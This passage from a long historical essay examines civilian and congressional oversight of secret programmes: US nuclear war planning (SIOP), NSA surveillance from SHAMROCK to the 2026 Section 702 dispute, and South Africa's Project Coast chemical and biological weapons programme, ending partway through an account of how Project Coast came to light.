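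Kennedy received his formal briefing on 13 September 1961. According to *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that the plan had 14 options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. The first would immediately launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons, and the last would launch 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons after at least 14 hours of preparation. Kennedy could order commanders to hold back strikes on certain countries or to make no direct attacks on cities. But Lemnitzer warned that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole", that carrying out only part of it involved grave risks, and that nobody could rework it quickly after the order had gone out.

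This was true because later bombers depended on earlier strikes. But the planners had built in that dependence themselves, and by September 1961 a president could no longer tell a military necessity from a design choice.

Power wanted to continue under the existing guidance, so the Joint Chiefs issued more detailed instructions for the next plan, SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962. It offered five main attack options, which one insider later called "five choices for massive retaliation". Some options were limited to targets away from cities, either nuclear forces alone or nuclear and other military forces. But the guidance still called for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and for significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

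McNamara had changed the attack options but kept the high damage requirement, which York had told him largely determined the size of the force. He accepted SIOP-63 and did not press for another overhaul. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review of June 1964 in which the damage requirement for the most important nuclear targets was 95 per cent. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, but planners did not provide them until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

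### Escape, or a choice not to look

This history can be read as delegation rather than escape. Only the President could order the plan into effect. Eisenhower approved the optimum mix and chose SAC's commander over Burke's alternative, and McNamara could have changed the damage criteria. Kistiakowsky got into Offutt as soon as a president insisted. Civilians also had some warning of what SAC intended. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes a report by Gerard Smith, a State Department official, on the destructiveness of SAC's attack plans. On this view, presidents and their secretaries kept their authority but chose not to use it for long periods, perhaps because the subject was horrifying and a detailed review would have taken months.

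This is largely right about authority but less convincing about knowledge. Eisenhower approved a general concept in February 1960 and learned in November how the planners had turned it into a war plan. His successors had to judge that plan using probabilities, damage criteria and casualty estimates that came mostly from the planners. They could have demanded more information, but they first had to know which assumptions mattered.

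The GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) shows how much discretion the process still left to officials below the President three decades later. The President issued a broad directive. The Secretary of Defense expanded it into a document of about 15 pages, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs used to prepare an annex of about 250 pages. The planning staff at Offutt then spent about 18 months producing the plan, deciding which installations to target and which weapon to assign to each. Officials at every level could follow the guidance from above as they understood it and still produce a plan containing strikes that no president had thought about.

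### The review of 1989 to 1991

Civilians examined the war plan most thoroughly at the end of the Cold War. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs began a major review in November 1989. The civilian most closely associated with it was Franklin Miller, who had been the Pentagon's director of nuclear targeting in the mid-1980s and became deputy assistant secretary for nuclear forces in the autumn of 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians did the work with little White House involvement. They reviewed individual targets and the rules for assigning weapons, which even civilians with the right clearances had often struggled to see.

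At that time the plan assigned about 12,000 weapons to some 8,500 targets, including unmanned reserve command posts and spare airstrips. It assigned four or more weapons to each of some important targets. For decades, planners had added targets as the country produced more warheads, a practice Decker had complained of in 1961. A former senior official said that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole". The supply of weapons was determining the choice of targets, although presidential guidance was based on the assumption that national objectives would determine it.

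The review removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. About half of the higher figure were in Eastern Europe, where the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, so planners would presumably have dropped them anyway. The other cuts, and the changes to the damage criteria and to the rules for assigning several weapons to one target, are better evidence of what close civilian scrutiny achieved.

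However, a former senior military official told the newspaper that military leaders had themselves asked for the review, because the forces had "taken on a life of their own". General Lee Butler, who had pushed for reform on the Joint Staff and then took command of SAC, promised to examine every target and weapon himself. Budget cuts, an arms treaty and criticism from Congress, academics and the press added pressure. Civilian access seems to have worked this time partly because powerful officers supported it.

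Congress remained outside the planning process. Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich asked GAO how the Pentagon turned nuclear policy into a war plan, but its auditors could not see the policy documents or the details of the plan. GAO acknowledged that it could not fully verify whether the process worked as officials had described. The Department of Defense read GAO's draft report and confirmed that it was accurate.

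SIOP-62 went from the planning staff to the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense, with no stage for review by any committee of Congress. The Joint Committee's 1954 powers covered the Pentagon's "utilization" of atomic energy, which on a generous reading could include plans for using the weapons, and individual members may have learned something informally. The committee's experts were useful on the subjects it supervised, such as reactors, warheads and the size of the stockpile. But they gave Congress no comparable check on the target list, although that list helped to determine how many warheads the military said it needed.

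## The National Security Agency: surveillance its overseers did not understand

Congress never saw the nuclear war plan, but its members knew it existed. Most of them knew far less about the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. President Truman created it by secret directive in 1952, and for decades no statute defined what it could do. In 1975, 2005 and 2013 the public learned that the NSA had been collecting Americans' messages or telephone records in ways most legislators had not known about. Congress eventually changed the law after each of these disclosures.

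### Telegrams and watch lists

The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) trace the oldest of these programmes, SHAMROCK, to August 1945, when army codebreakers persuaded three telegraph companies to hand over copies of international telegrams. The companies feared prosecution. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal reassured them in 1947, and his successor did so in 1949. The companies seem to have received no further assurance, but SHAMROCK continued until May 1975.

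In the 1960s the companies that gave telegrams to the NSA under SHAMROCK began to supply them on magnetic tape instead of paper, so the agency could search them by computer for particular names. This made the programme far more intrusive, but no elected official had to approve the change. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

Some of the names came from a watch list. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017) reproduces a message of 20 October 1967 in which General William Yarborough, the army's intelligence chief, asked for any evidence of foreign influence over civil disturbances in the United States. Other agencies then sent the NSA names of Americans whose international communications they wanted to see. The list eventually included Ralph Abernathy, a civil rights leader, the actor Donald Sutherland and the group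 Vietnam Veterans Against the War. Allen, the NSA's director in 1975, put the total at roughly 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973, more than a quarter of them in drug cases.

In a memo of 1 July 1969, printed among the exhibits to the Church Committee's hearings (1975), an assistant director of the NSA named this work MINARET and restricted access to it. MINARET reports carried no sign that the NSA had produced them. The NSA also held biographical files on 73,000 American citizens. Burr found that even the agency's own historians had confused these files with the watch list in its official history.

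The Senate set up the Church Committee, under Senator Frank Church of Idaho, after newspapers published articles about the CIA in late 1974. L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer whom the committee assigned to investigate the NSA, recalled in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he and many of his colleagues were unfamiliar with foreign intelligence. Louis Tordella, the NSA's long-serving deputy director, told Snider that he sometimes went years without hearing anything about SHAMROCK.

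Lieutenant General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, defended the watch list in public testimony on 29 October (NSA, 1975). He said it responded to requirements from other agencies. This was largely true, but a request from the army or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not make the surveillance legal. Allen had ended the watch list in 1973, after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned its legality. The committee postponed discussing SHAMROCK that day because the executive branch objected to discussing it in public, but Church read a report on it into the record a week later.

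Officials across the executive branch asked the NSA to add names to MINARET's watch list, so that programme mainly escaped oversight by Congress and the courts. SHAMROCK seems to have eventually escaped oversight by civilian leaders in the executive branch as well, since the last cabinet officer known to have reassured the companies left office in 1950.

### A secret court

The Church Committee's findings led to the permanent intelligence committees of 1976 and 1977 and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now had to show a judge probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges the Chief Justice chooses from the ordinary federal courts. These judges don't have to win elections and can refuse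 a request, which gives them an advantage over a committee that members join reluctantly.

The court met in secret, however, and usually heard only the government's side. Nobody representing the target could challenge a technical claim or call another expert. A judge could test an application against the law, but had to take most facts about how the surveillance worked from the agency that wanted to carry it out. This did much more harm once the government began asking for millions of people's records at once than when each case concerned one person's telephone.

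### The warrantless programme

On 4 October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain communications between the United States and other countries without going to the court. He also authorised it to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. Civilian control was intact, because the NSA was obeying the President, but his authorisation bypassed Congress and the court.

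The inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified account of the programme in July 2009. They found that John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early legal opinions alone, and that even the head of his office was not cleared to know about the work. Other lawyers who examined the opinions in 2003 and 2004 found serious factual and legal flaws. Senior officials were ready to resign in March 2004 before Bush agreed to change the programme. Secrecy had kept out reviewers inside the executive branch who found mistakes fairly quickly once they were admitted.

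Some legislators knew about the programme. The inspectors general counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before the press revealed part of the programme in December 2005. The first briefing was for the senior members of the two intelligence committees. For years the administration told only them and a few party leaders, who could not take notes, consult their staff or discuss it with other members.

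Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney on 17 July 2003, after a briefing that day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without advice. He kept a sealed copy as proof that he had objected. When he released the letter in 2005, Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Rockefeller had never raised such doubts with him. Roberts added that a senator has many ways to influence the executive and should not plead helplessness.

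Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have demanded a wider briefing or tried to delay the intelligence bill. But he needed other senators' votes and could not have told them his reasons. He could also have described the programme on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. That would have exposed a secret operation on the judgement of one man who had just admitted he did not understand it. A briefing on these terms let the executive show that it had informed Congress, while the members who attended could do little with the information.

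Briefing only a few members of Congress on the NSA's programme may have been unlawful. The law allowed the President to limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service argued in January 2006 that this exception did not appear to cover the programme, because it collected intelligence and did not try to influence events abroad. The administration maintained that it had informed the right people.

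The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. In 2008 Congress gave such surveillance a new legal basis, Section 702 of FISA, under which the court approves general rules each year but not individual targets. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, the government had also first sought the court's approval for the bulk collection of telephone records in 2006, under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, and the court then renewed its permission about every 90 days.

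### How the alert list worked

Telephone companies sent the NSA their call records every day. The records included details such as which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone had said. Nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later said that this would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse permission, but it had approved the collection because officials swore that it was vital to finding terrorists and proposed strict limits on using the records.

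The main limit was that an analyst could search the archive only with a telephone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a specified terrorist group. The standard required facts that would make a prudent person suspicious, and suspicion of an American could not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers, and computers searched each day's new records for calls involving them. In an August 2006 report, the agency told the court that officials added a foreign number only after checking that it met the suspicion standard. A domestic number, it said, needed a legal review and either the court's own approval or direct contact with an approved foreign number. The agency said the list held 3,980 numbers, all of which had qualified.

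In reality, the agency had built the list before the court's first order, and it contained every number that interested counterterrorism analysts. Computers compared them all with the incoming records, and the NSA applied the suspicion standard only when an analyst wanted to look further into a match. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 per cent, had the required approval. The NSA had made such comparisons daily since the earliest days of the court's authorisation, and the government conceded that the court's orders prohibited them.

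Judge Reggie Walton set out these facts in an order of 2 March 2009, along with several other violations:

| What happened | When | Numbers used without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Computers compared the alert list with new records | from May 2006; reported January 2009 | 15,900 on the list at the time of the report |
| 31 analysts searched the records without knowing it | five days in April 2008 | 2,373 |
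| One analyst had not installed the corrected software | reported December 2008 | 5 |
| Two analysts searched despite the correction and extra training | December 2008 to January 2009 | 280 |
| A second automated tool searched the records routinely | May 2006 to February 2009 | no total given |

The agency said some staff thought the suspicion standard covered only "archived" data, not records that had just arrived. Walton found that this "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so on this reading it could also decide when the court's rule took effect.

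The NSA also had to explain why it had misdescribed the list in every report for more than two years. A lawyer in its general counsel's office had drafted the August 2006 report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody who knew the system corrected the draft, and later reports repeated its description of the list. The technical staff and the lawyers had used the same terms to mean different things, and neither group noticed. The agency admitted that "no single person" had fully understood the system's technical design.

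Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was obeying the rules. He no longer trusted the government to ensure compliance, and he thought the limits on searching had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". But the government still called the records vital, so he let the NSA keep collecting them but restricted access. Analysts now needed the court's permission for each search, except for technical work or when a life was in immediate danger. In such an emergency, the government had to notify the court by five o'clock on the next business day.

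Walton also asked for better evidence that the records were worth collecting. In nearly three years the programme had given the FBI 275 reports on 2,549 telephone numbers, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that resulted. He did not consider opening a preliminary investigation especially significant. He had to weigh the violations against a benefit he could not measure himself, and most legislators who voted on the law were in the same position.

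### Error and deceit

The evidence does not suggest that the lawyer who wrote the August 2006 report set out to fool the court, since someone planning to lie would be unlikely to ask colleagues to check every word. But the same general counsel's office had approved procedures that allowed unapproved numbers on the alert list, and then told the court that the numbers had approval. Walton also suspected that the real cause was the agency's decision to handle these records like its other collections, to which the court's rules did not apply. The staff may have been sincere, but they did not take the court's conditions seriously enough to check whether the machines met them.

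In Feaver's model, a heavier penalty discourages evasion, but it would probably have deterred few of the 31 analysts, who did not know they were searching the restricted records. A heavier penalty might have encouraged their superiors to test the system earlier. Questioning honest witnesses could not reveal the problem, because they believed the mistaken description. To find it, engineers had to trace what each piece of software did with the data. When the NSA's director ordered such a review in January 2009, it uncovered the second automated tool within weeks.

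James Clapper's testimony of 12 March 2013 is closer to deceit. In an open hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden's staff had sent him the question a day earlier. Clapper later apologised for an answer he called clearly erroneous, and his office said he had not been thinking of the telephone records. The committee's members already knew about the programme that collected those records, but his answer could have misled the public and much of the rest of Congress.

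### The agency's defence

Defenders of the NSA can point out that many judges approved the telephone-records programme, dozens of times in all, and that lawyers at the Department of Justice signed the applications. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the executive prepared a classified explanation for members to read. The government told the court about the alert list, and the stamp on the March 2009 order indicates that the executive gave the order to Congress three days later. SHAMROCK had far fewer checks.

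The self-reporting deserves some credit, although people outside the NSA prompted part of it. The U.S. government (2009) told the court in its February memorandum that Justice Department lawyers had attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January, where the alert list came up. The government formally notified the court six days later. The lawyers could have asked the same questions in 2006, but once they did ask, the government disclosed the violations promptly, and Walton's order drew heavily on the NSA's own admissions.

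The court's repeated approvals are weaker evidence because, until 2009, the judges who renewed the programme relied on a false description of it. In 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the classified explanation on to other members, many of whom had just entered Congress. Those members then voted to extend a law without knowing how the executive and the court interpreted it. The committee, rather than the NSA, was responsible for that.

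### What the committees lacked

Zegart's book *Eyes on Spies* (2011) places much of the blame on Congress. Bob Graham estimated that members need about four years to learn the basics. At that rate, a representative who joined the House committee in 2003 would have become competent in about 2007. She would have served only about two years after that when the alert list came to light, and would have had to leave in 2011 under the eight-year limit.

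Members of Congress also had little electoral reason to master the NSA's databases. The intelligence committees could not easily punish the agency, because the appropriations committees controlled its money. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, had recommended giving one committee power over both oversight and funding, but Congress declined. In Zegart's view, Congress was partly responsible for its weak oversight, along with secrecy and presidential resistance, because it wrote its own rules on committee terms and budgets.

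Inexperienced members also find it hard to ask the right question. Representative Justin Amash of Michigan complained in October 2013 that briefings turned into a guessing game, in which a member might have to ask whether the government had a moon base or a talking bear. Officials could answer truthfully without revealing a programme unless someone described it accurately enough.

Zegart's evidence explains 2006 better than 2013. Wyden had sat on the Senate committee since 2001, and that experience had given him a good understanding of the telephone-records programme. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. Because the interpretation was classified, he could not reveal it, and so could not build a majority.

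### A leak and a reform

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had supplied it. Within months the executive had declassified Walton's order and many related papers, so voters learned in 2013 of violations that judges had known about since 2009.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported on the telephone records programme in January 2014. The Board had access to classified material and identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, while the other two disagreed. The Board found no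 evidence of bad faith in the violations of 2009 and attributed them to the programme's size and technical complexity.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also held that Section 215 did not permit the collection. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could obtain records connected with a particular number if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved. The law also let that court hear from independent advisers, to reduce its dependence on the government's account, and required the executive to declassify important opinions as far as possible.

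The smaller programme had technical trouble too. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no authority to hold. This time the NSA suspended the programme itself, before Congress let the power expire in March 2020. The Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

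Leaks started the public debate in 2005 and 2013, as press reports had in 1974. They informed voters and legislators whom classified briefings had excluded, but they are a poor substitute for regular review. They come years late, and their timing depends on a source and an editor. Snowden also took documents about foreign intelligence operations unrelated to Americans' telephone records, and officials argued that publishing them had done serious harm. A leak could not have uncovered the alert-list violations in 2006, because nobody yet understood them well enough to disclose them.

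### The law and the Oversight Board in late 2026

Section 702, the law that grew out of the warrantless programme, remains in dispute. Officials may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect the messages those people exchange with Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site, puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823. Reformers want the FBI to obtain a warrant before it searches the collected messages for an American's communications.

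Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that legislators would have to reconsider it regularly. The House voted by 235 to 191 in April 2026 to extend it to 2029, but in June the Senate refused by 52 to 47 to take up the bill. Some Democrats had withdrawn their support after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Section 702 was then automatically repealed on 12 June, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

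The surveillance continued after the lapse because the court had approved a year's collection in March, and the law lets existing approvals remain in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began to refuse requests. An expiry date gives Congress a power similar to refusing money, but here the sanction takes effect nine months after Congress fails to act.

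Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the surveillance law before newly elected members took their seats. Wyden opposed a renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to put the extension into the annual defence bill, where a separate vote on warrants would be unlikely.

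The agencies have a better compliance record than in 2009. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a sympathetic account of an Oversight Board staff report, gives a compliance rate above 99 per cent for choosing targets and 98.5 per cent for the FBI's searches about Americans. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described the increase of about a third from 2024 to 2025 as slight. Wyden (2026) complained in a press release that sensitive searches, which concern journalists and political or religious organisations, had more than tripled and that the FBI would not explain why.

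The Board that produced the report is much weaker than it was in 2014. Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum. Two of them sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that the Board would become "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The appeals court in Washington suspended his ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025) and heard the case in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the argument of the dismissed members' lawyer that Congress had deliberately moved the Board out of the President's office to make it independent.

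Legislators also lack access to some of the law's current interpretation. Wyden has raised concerns about a secret reading of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. The Board discussed it in a classified annex in 2023, but Wyden found no mention of it in the 2026 report. The court's March 2026 order remains unpublished. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the administration was almost two weeks late in releasing a surveillance court opinion that could strengthen the case for reform.

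## Project Coast: a secret weapons laboratory run by its only expert

Project Coast was South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, which ran from 1981 to 1995. Unlike the National Security Agency's telephone-records system, which no single person fully understood, Project Coast had one person who understood nearly all of it, a military doctor named Wouter Basson. His superiors understood very little. The programme was also weakly reviewed and received money from a secret defence account.

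Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined abuses under apartheid, produced its *Special Investigation into Project Coast* after public hearings in 1998. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, added interviews with scientists and testimony from Basson's criminal trial. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Gould and Folb had also investigated the programme for the commission.

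### Who was in charge

Until 1973 South Africa had a civilian Defence Secretary, equal in authority to the head of the armed forces, who had to approve everything the military bought. The government then abolished the post and gave its work to an officer who ranked below the chief of the defence force. Gould and Folb think civilians lost control of the military at this point. For most of the programme's life the Minister of Defence was General Magnus Malan, a former chief of the defence force, who held the post from 1980 to 1991.

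Malan's ministry supervised Project Coast through a Co-ordinating Management Committee. The chief of the defence force chaired it, and its members included the Surgeon-General and the heads of military finance and intelligence. The Surgeon-General (General Daniel Knobel from 1988) officially managed the project, but Basson, the project officer, ran it from day to day. Basson was also the committee's secretary and kept all its documents.

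The committee usually met once a year to approve the budget. Knobel testified that Basson described progress only in broad terms because the members lacked the scientific knowledge to discuss experiments. A technical working group was supposed to plan the research in detail, but Basson was its only constant member. Many scientists said at his trial that they had never heard of the group.

Basson also took orders that bypassed the committee. His office was at Special Forces headquarters, and the police, military intelligence and the minister could all give him instructions directly. General Kat Liebenberg, who rose from head of Special Forces to chief of the defence force, sometimes adjourned committee meetings to talk to him in private. Bale's *South Africa Project Coast* suggests that an unofficial chain of command may have operated alongside the official one.

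### Companies that were not what they seemed

The minister authorised three front companies, which looked like private businesses but belonged to the military. Delta G Scientific made chemical agents. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on biological agents and tested Delta G's products on animals. Infladel handled administration and passed money from the secret defence account to the other two. The military argued that such companies could buy equipment abroad despite sanctions, pay scientists better than the army could and let them keep in touch with foreign colleagues.

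The disguise had these advantages, but it also kept out auditors. Delta G employed 165 people in 1987, only about 20 of them research scientists, and took on some commercial work to support its cover story. When raw materials arrived, staff replaced their labels with code names. Even the production manager did not officially know what his plant was making, although he could often work it out. To protect the state's hidden ownership, directors signed undated forms transferring their shares, which an auditor kept in his safe.

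Companies that were not official fronts also worked for the project, making protective clothing and some of the assassination weapons. They were mostly run by former members of Basson's medical unit, and the committee had no control over them. The official fronts' disguise was much less effective among scientists. According to Gould and Folb, it was an open secret in the small Afrikaans-speaking scientific community that Delta G worked on chemical warfare and Roodeplaat on biological warfare. A university chemist in Pretoria may therefore have known more about these two companies than the officials who checked their accounts.

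### A payment from request to approval

According to testimony at Basson's trial, a typical foreign payment in the late 1980s began with the committee approving a general objective for the year, such as studying a class of chemical agents, and a budget for it. When Basson wanted to spend some of the money abroad, he telephoned Major Hercules Orffer of Military Intelligence from his car. Orffer waited outside his office in civilian clothes until Basson drove up, handed him a brown envelope and left.

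The envelope contained an instruction to send a sum to a foreign account, with a short description of its purpose. According to Orffer, Basson's signature was enough, and nobody else had to confirm the description. Military Intelligence then arranged the transfer through the Reserve Bank, using intermediate accounts so that nobody could trace the money to the defence force. Once the money arrived, Military Intelligence had no control over it and received no invoice showing what Basson had bought.

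Two auditors reviewed these transactions. Brigadier Hein Pfeil, the internal auditor, checked that the forms had the right signatures and that total spending was within the budget. About every three months he assured Knobel that all was well. Pfeil did not know exactly what equipment Basson was buying, so he could not check whether it had arrived. The external auditor, Pierre Theron, relied on the documents he saw and on Basson's explanations, and never inspected the laboratories. He told the court that an officer in charge of secret deals must be above reproach, because an auditor usually has only the officer's word to rely on. Knobel could have inspected the laboratories himself, but he visited Delta G once, on a Sunday, and Roodeplaat twice, after working hours.

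Basson described stricter controls to the commission. He said he had no power to sign for money, and that large payments needed the committee's approval and Knobel's written authorisation. Gould and Folb point out that Orffer's evidence contradicts this. Even if Basson was right, Knobel would have been authorising payments for a programme whose technical side he admitted he did not understand.

General Witkop Badenhorst, who took over Military Intelligence in April 1989, began demanding detailed reasons for spending on secret projects. He could not require this of Project Coast because it belonged to the military medical service, so he asked to be relieved of responsibility for its money. In 1990 the chief of the defence force transferred that responsibility to the finance staff, whose new head, Vice-Admiral Murray, found that his office had no contracts for the project's purchases.

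Murray, the finance chief, had the authority to question Basson's spending, and in July 1992 he asked Knobel for the committee's minutes. He heard that they were in a safe somewhere, and that the only person who could reach them was abroad. In November he received a letter from Knobel, which Basson had written, saying that there was no point in reading them. When the military's Inspector-General wanted an independent audit, Basson advised the committee against it on security grounds.

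### What the laboratories made

The programme's official aims included controlling crowds and protecting troops from chemical attack. Crowd control had become urgent for the government in 1976, when police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto and provoked condemnation abroad. The need to protect troops supposedly arose from the war in Angola, but Gould and Folb found no reliable evidence that South African troops had faced chemical weapons there. Defensive work became a priority only about five years after the project began.

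The quantities below come mainly from Hennie Jordaan, a senior chemist at Delta G, whose recollections match documents the commission used.

| Substance | Amount | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| CR, a tear gas stronger than the usual kind | about 20 tons (another employee estimated 24) | how often security forces used it inside South Africa |
| CS, the usual tear gas | about 1 ton | nothing significant |
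| Methaqualone, a sedative sold on the street as Mandrax | about 1 ton | its purpose and what happened to it |
| MDMA, the drug ecstasy | just under 1 ton | its purpose and what happened to it |
| BZ, a drug that causes confusion | about 1 kilogram | the trial judge found that the project had also bought tons of it |

Officials said the street drugs were meant to calm crowds, but no witness could tell the commission anything about tests of the confiscated tablets that police had supplied for this purpose. According to papers from Knobel, the military tested methaqualone in 1988 and gave it up because it acted too slowly. Yet in late 1991 the committee sent Basson to Croatia to buy another 500 kilograms of it. The deal lost millions of rand and led to his arrest in Switzerland. The military claimed to have dumped its drugs in the sea in January 1993. The commission doubted this and strongly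 suspected that some had reached the streets, although it could not trace any there.

Roodeplaat developed poisons that would be hard to detect after death. Investigators later found a document known as the "Verkope" (sales) list, which included poisoned cigarettes, milk and whisky. The laboratory's head of research confirmed that he had drawn it up when he had to supply toxins to a group of men. About 18 per cent of Roodeplaat's projects concerned fertility. Its first director testified that the aim was a contraceptive vaccine to give to black women without their knowledge, but the laboratory never produced one.

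Members of the security forces murdered opponents and prisoners, in some cases with drugs. It is harder to show which killings involved the project's products. The Reverend Frank Chikane, an anti-apartheid leader, survived poisoning in 1989. Prosecutors linked the poison to Roodeplaat, but the evidence was not conclusive. Four investigations into a possible chemical attack on Mozambican troops in January 1992 reached no agreed conclusion. Gould and Folb found no sign that either company had stockpiled lethal agents on a large scale.

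Senior officers considered Project Coast a success, but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission called its research "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". Secrecy had protected both poor and criminal work, because no outside scientist could review either. In 1998 Folb, a professor of pharmacology at the University of Cape Town, helped the commission make sense of the documents within months.

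Much earlier, between 1985 and 1987, he had written to the Minister of Health and the head of the police forensic service for information, because patients' injuries suggested that police were using more than one kind of tear gas. Neither replied. McCubbins and Schwartz called this sort of outside complaint a fire alarm, but his went to officials who had no wish to investigate.

### Who profited

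No complete figure for Project Coast's cost exists. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission put it at tens, and possibly hundreds, of millions of rand. A forensic auditor calculated that Delta G alone had cost about R127.5 million, made up of R40 million for buildings and equipment, R50.5 million for operations and R37 million for turning it into a private company.

Liebenberg, relying on Basson's advice, proposed selling Delta G to its existing shareholders at 40 per cent below its value of R20 million. The state would also pay R37 million, nearly twice the company's value, to cancel five years of contracts. Delta G's managing director, Philip Mijburgh, who was Basson's friend and Malan's nephew, made about R15 million.

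Malan, Finance Minister Barend du Plessis and the Auditor-General attended the meeting that approved the plan. Du Plessis later testified that he had relied on the Auditor-General, and that nobody had told him about Mijburgh's family connection or any interest Basson might have in the deal. In September 1991 the privatisation also went before a committee on sensitive state projects. Gould and Folb describe this committee as parliamentary, but the four members they name were all ministers. Two military analysts told them that the committee was probably little more than window dressing.

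When the state gave up Roodeplaat, the company's shareholders received about R18 million in total. About half of this went to a company and a trust connected with Roodeplaat's managing director. Gould and Folb list payments of more than a million rand to only about half of the recipients, although Oppermann (1997) reported in *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* that all ten shareholders became millionaires overnight.

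Prosecutors alleged that Basson had also stolen from the project through companies he set up in the Cayman Islands in 1986, and in an early charge sheet they put the fraud at R50 million. He replied that he had needed such companies to hide the military's purchases from foreign governments. The judge accepted this explanation and said that people who evade sanctions have to use false documents. Embezzlers also use false invoices, so the methods that hid the project's purchases made it very difficult to prove whether Basson had stolen from it.

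### How the programme came to light

In March 1991 F. W. de Klerk, president since 1989, forbade the project to make lethal chemical agents. He did not stop its other work, and deliveries of ecstasy continued until February 1993. In 1992 he asked General Pierre Steyn to investigate claims that security forces were secretly stirring up political violence. Liebenberg told Steyn, "Don't scratch where it does not itch." Burglars took Steyn's computer from his home, and he found himself under surveillance. Also in 1992, the Office for Serious Economic Offences, which investigated major fraud, began to examine the project.

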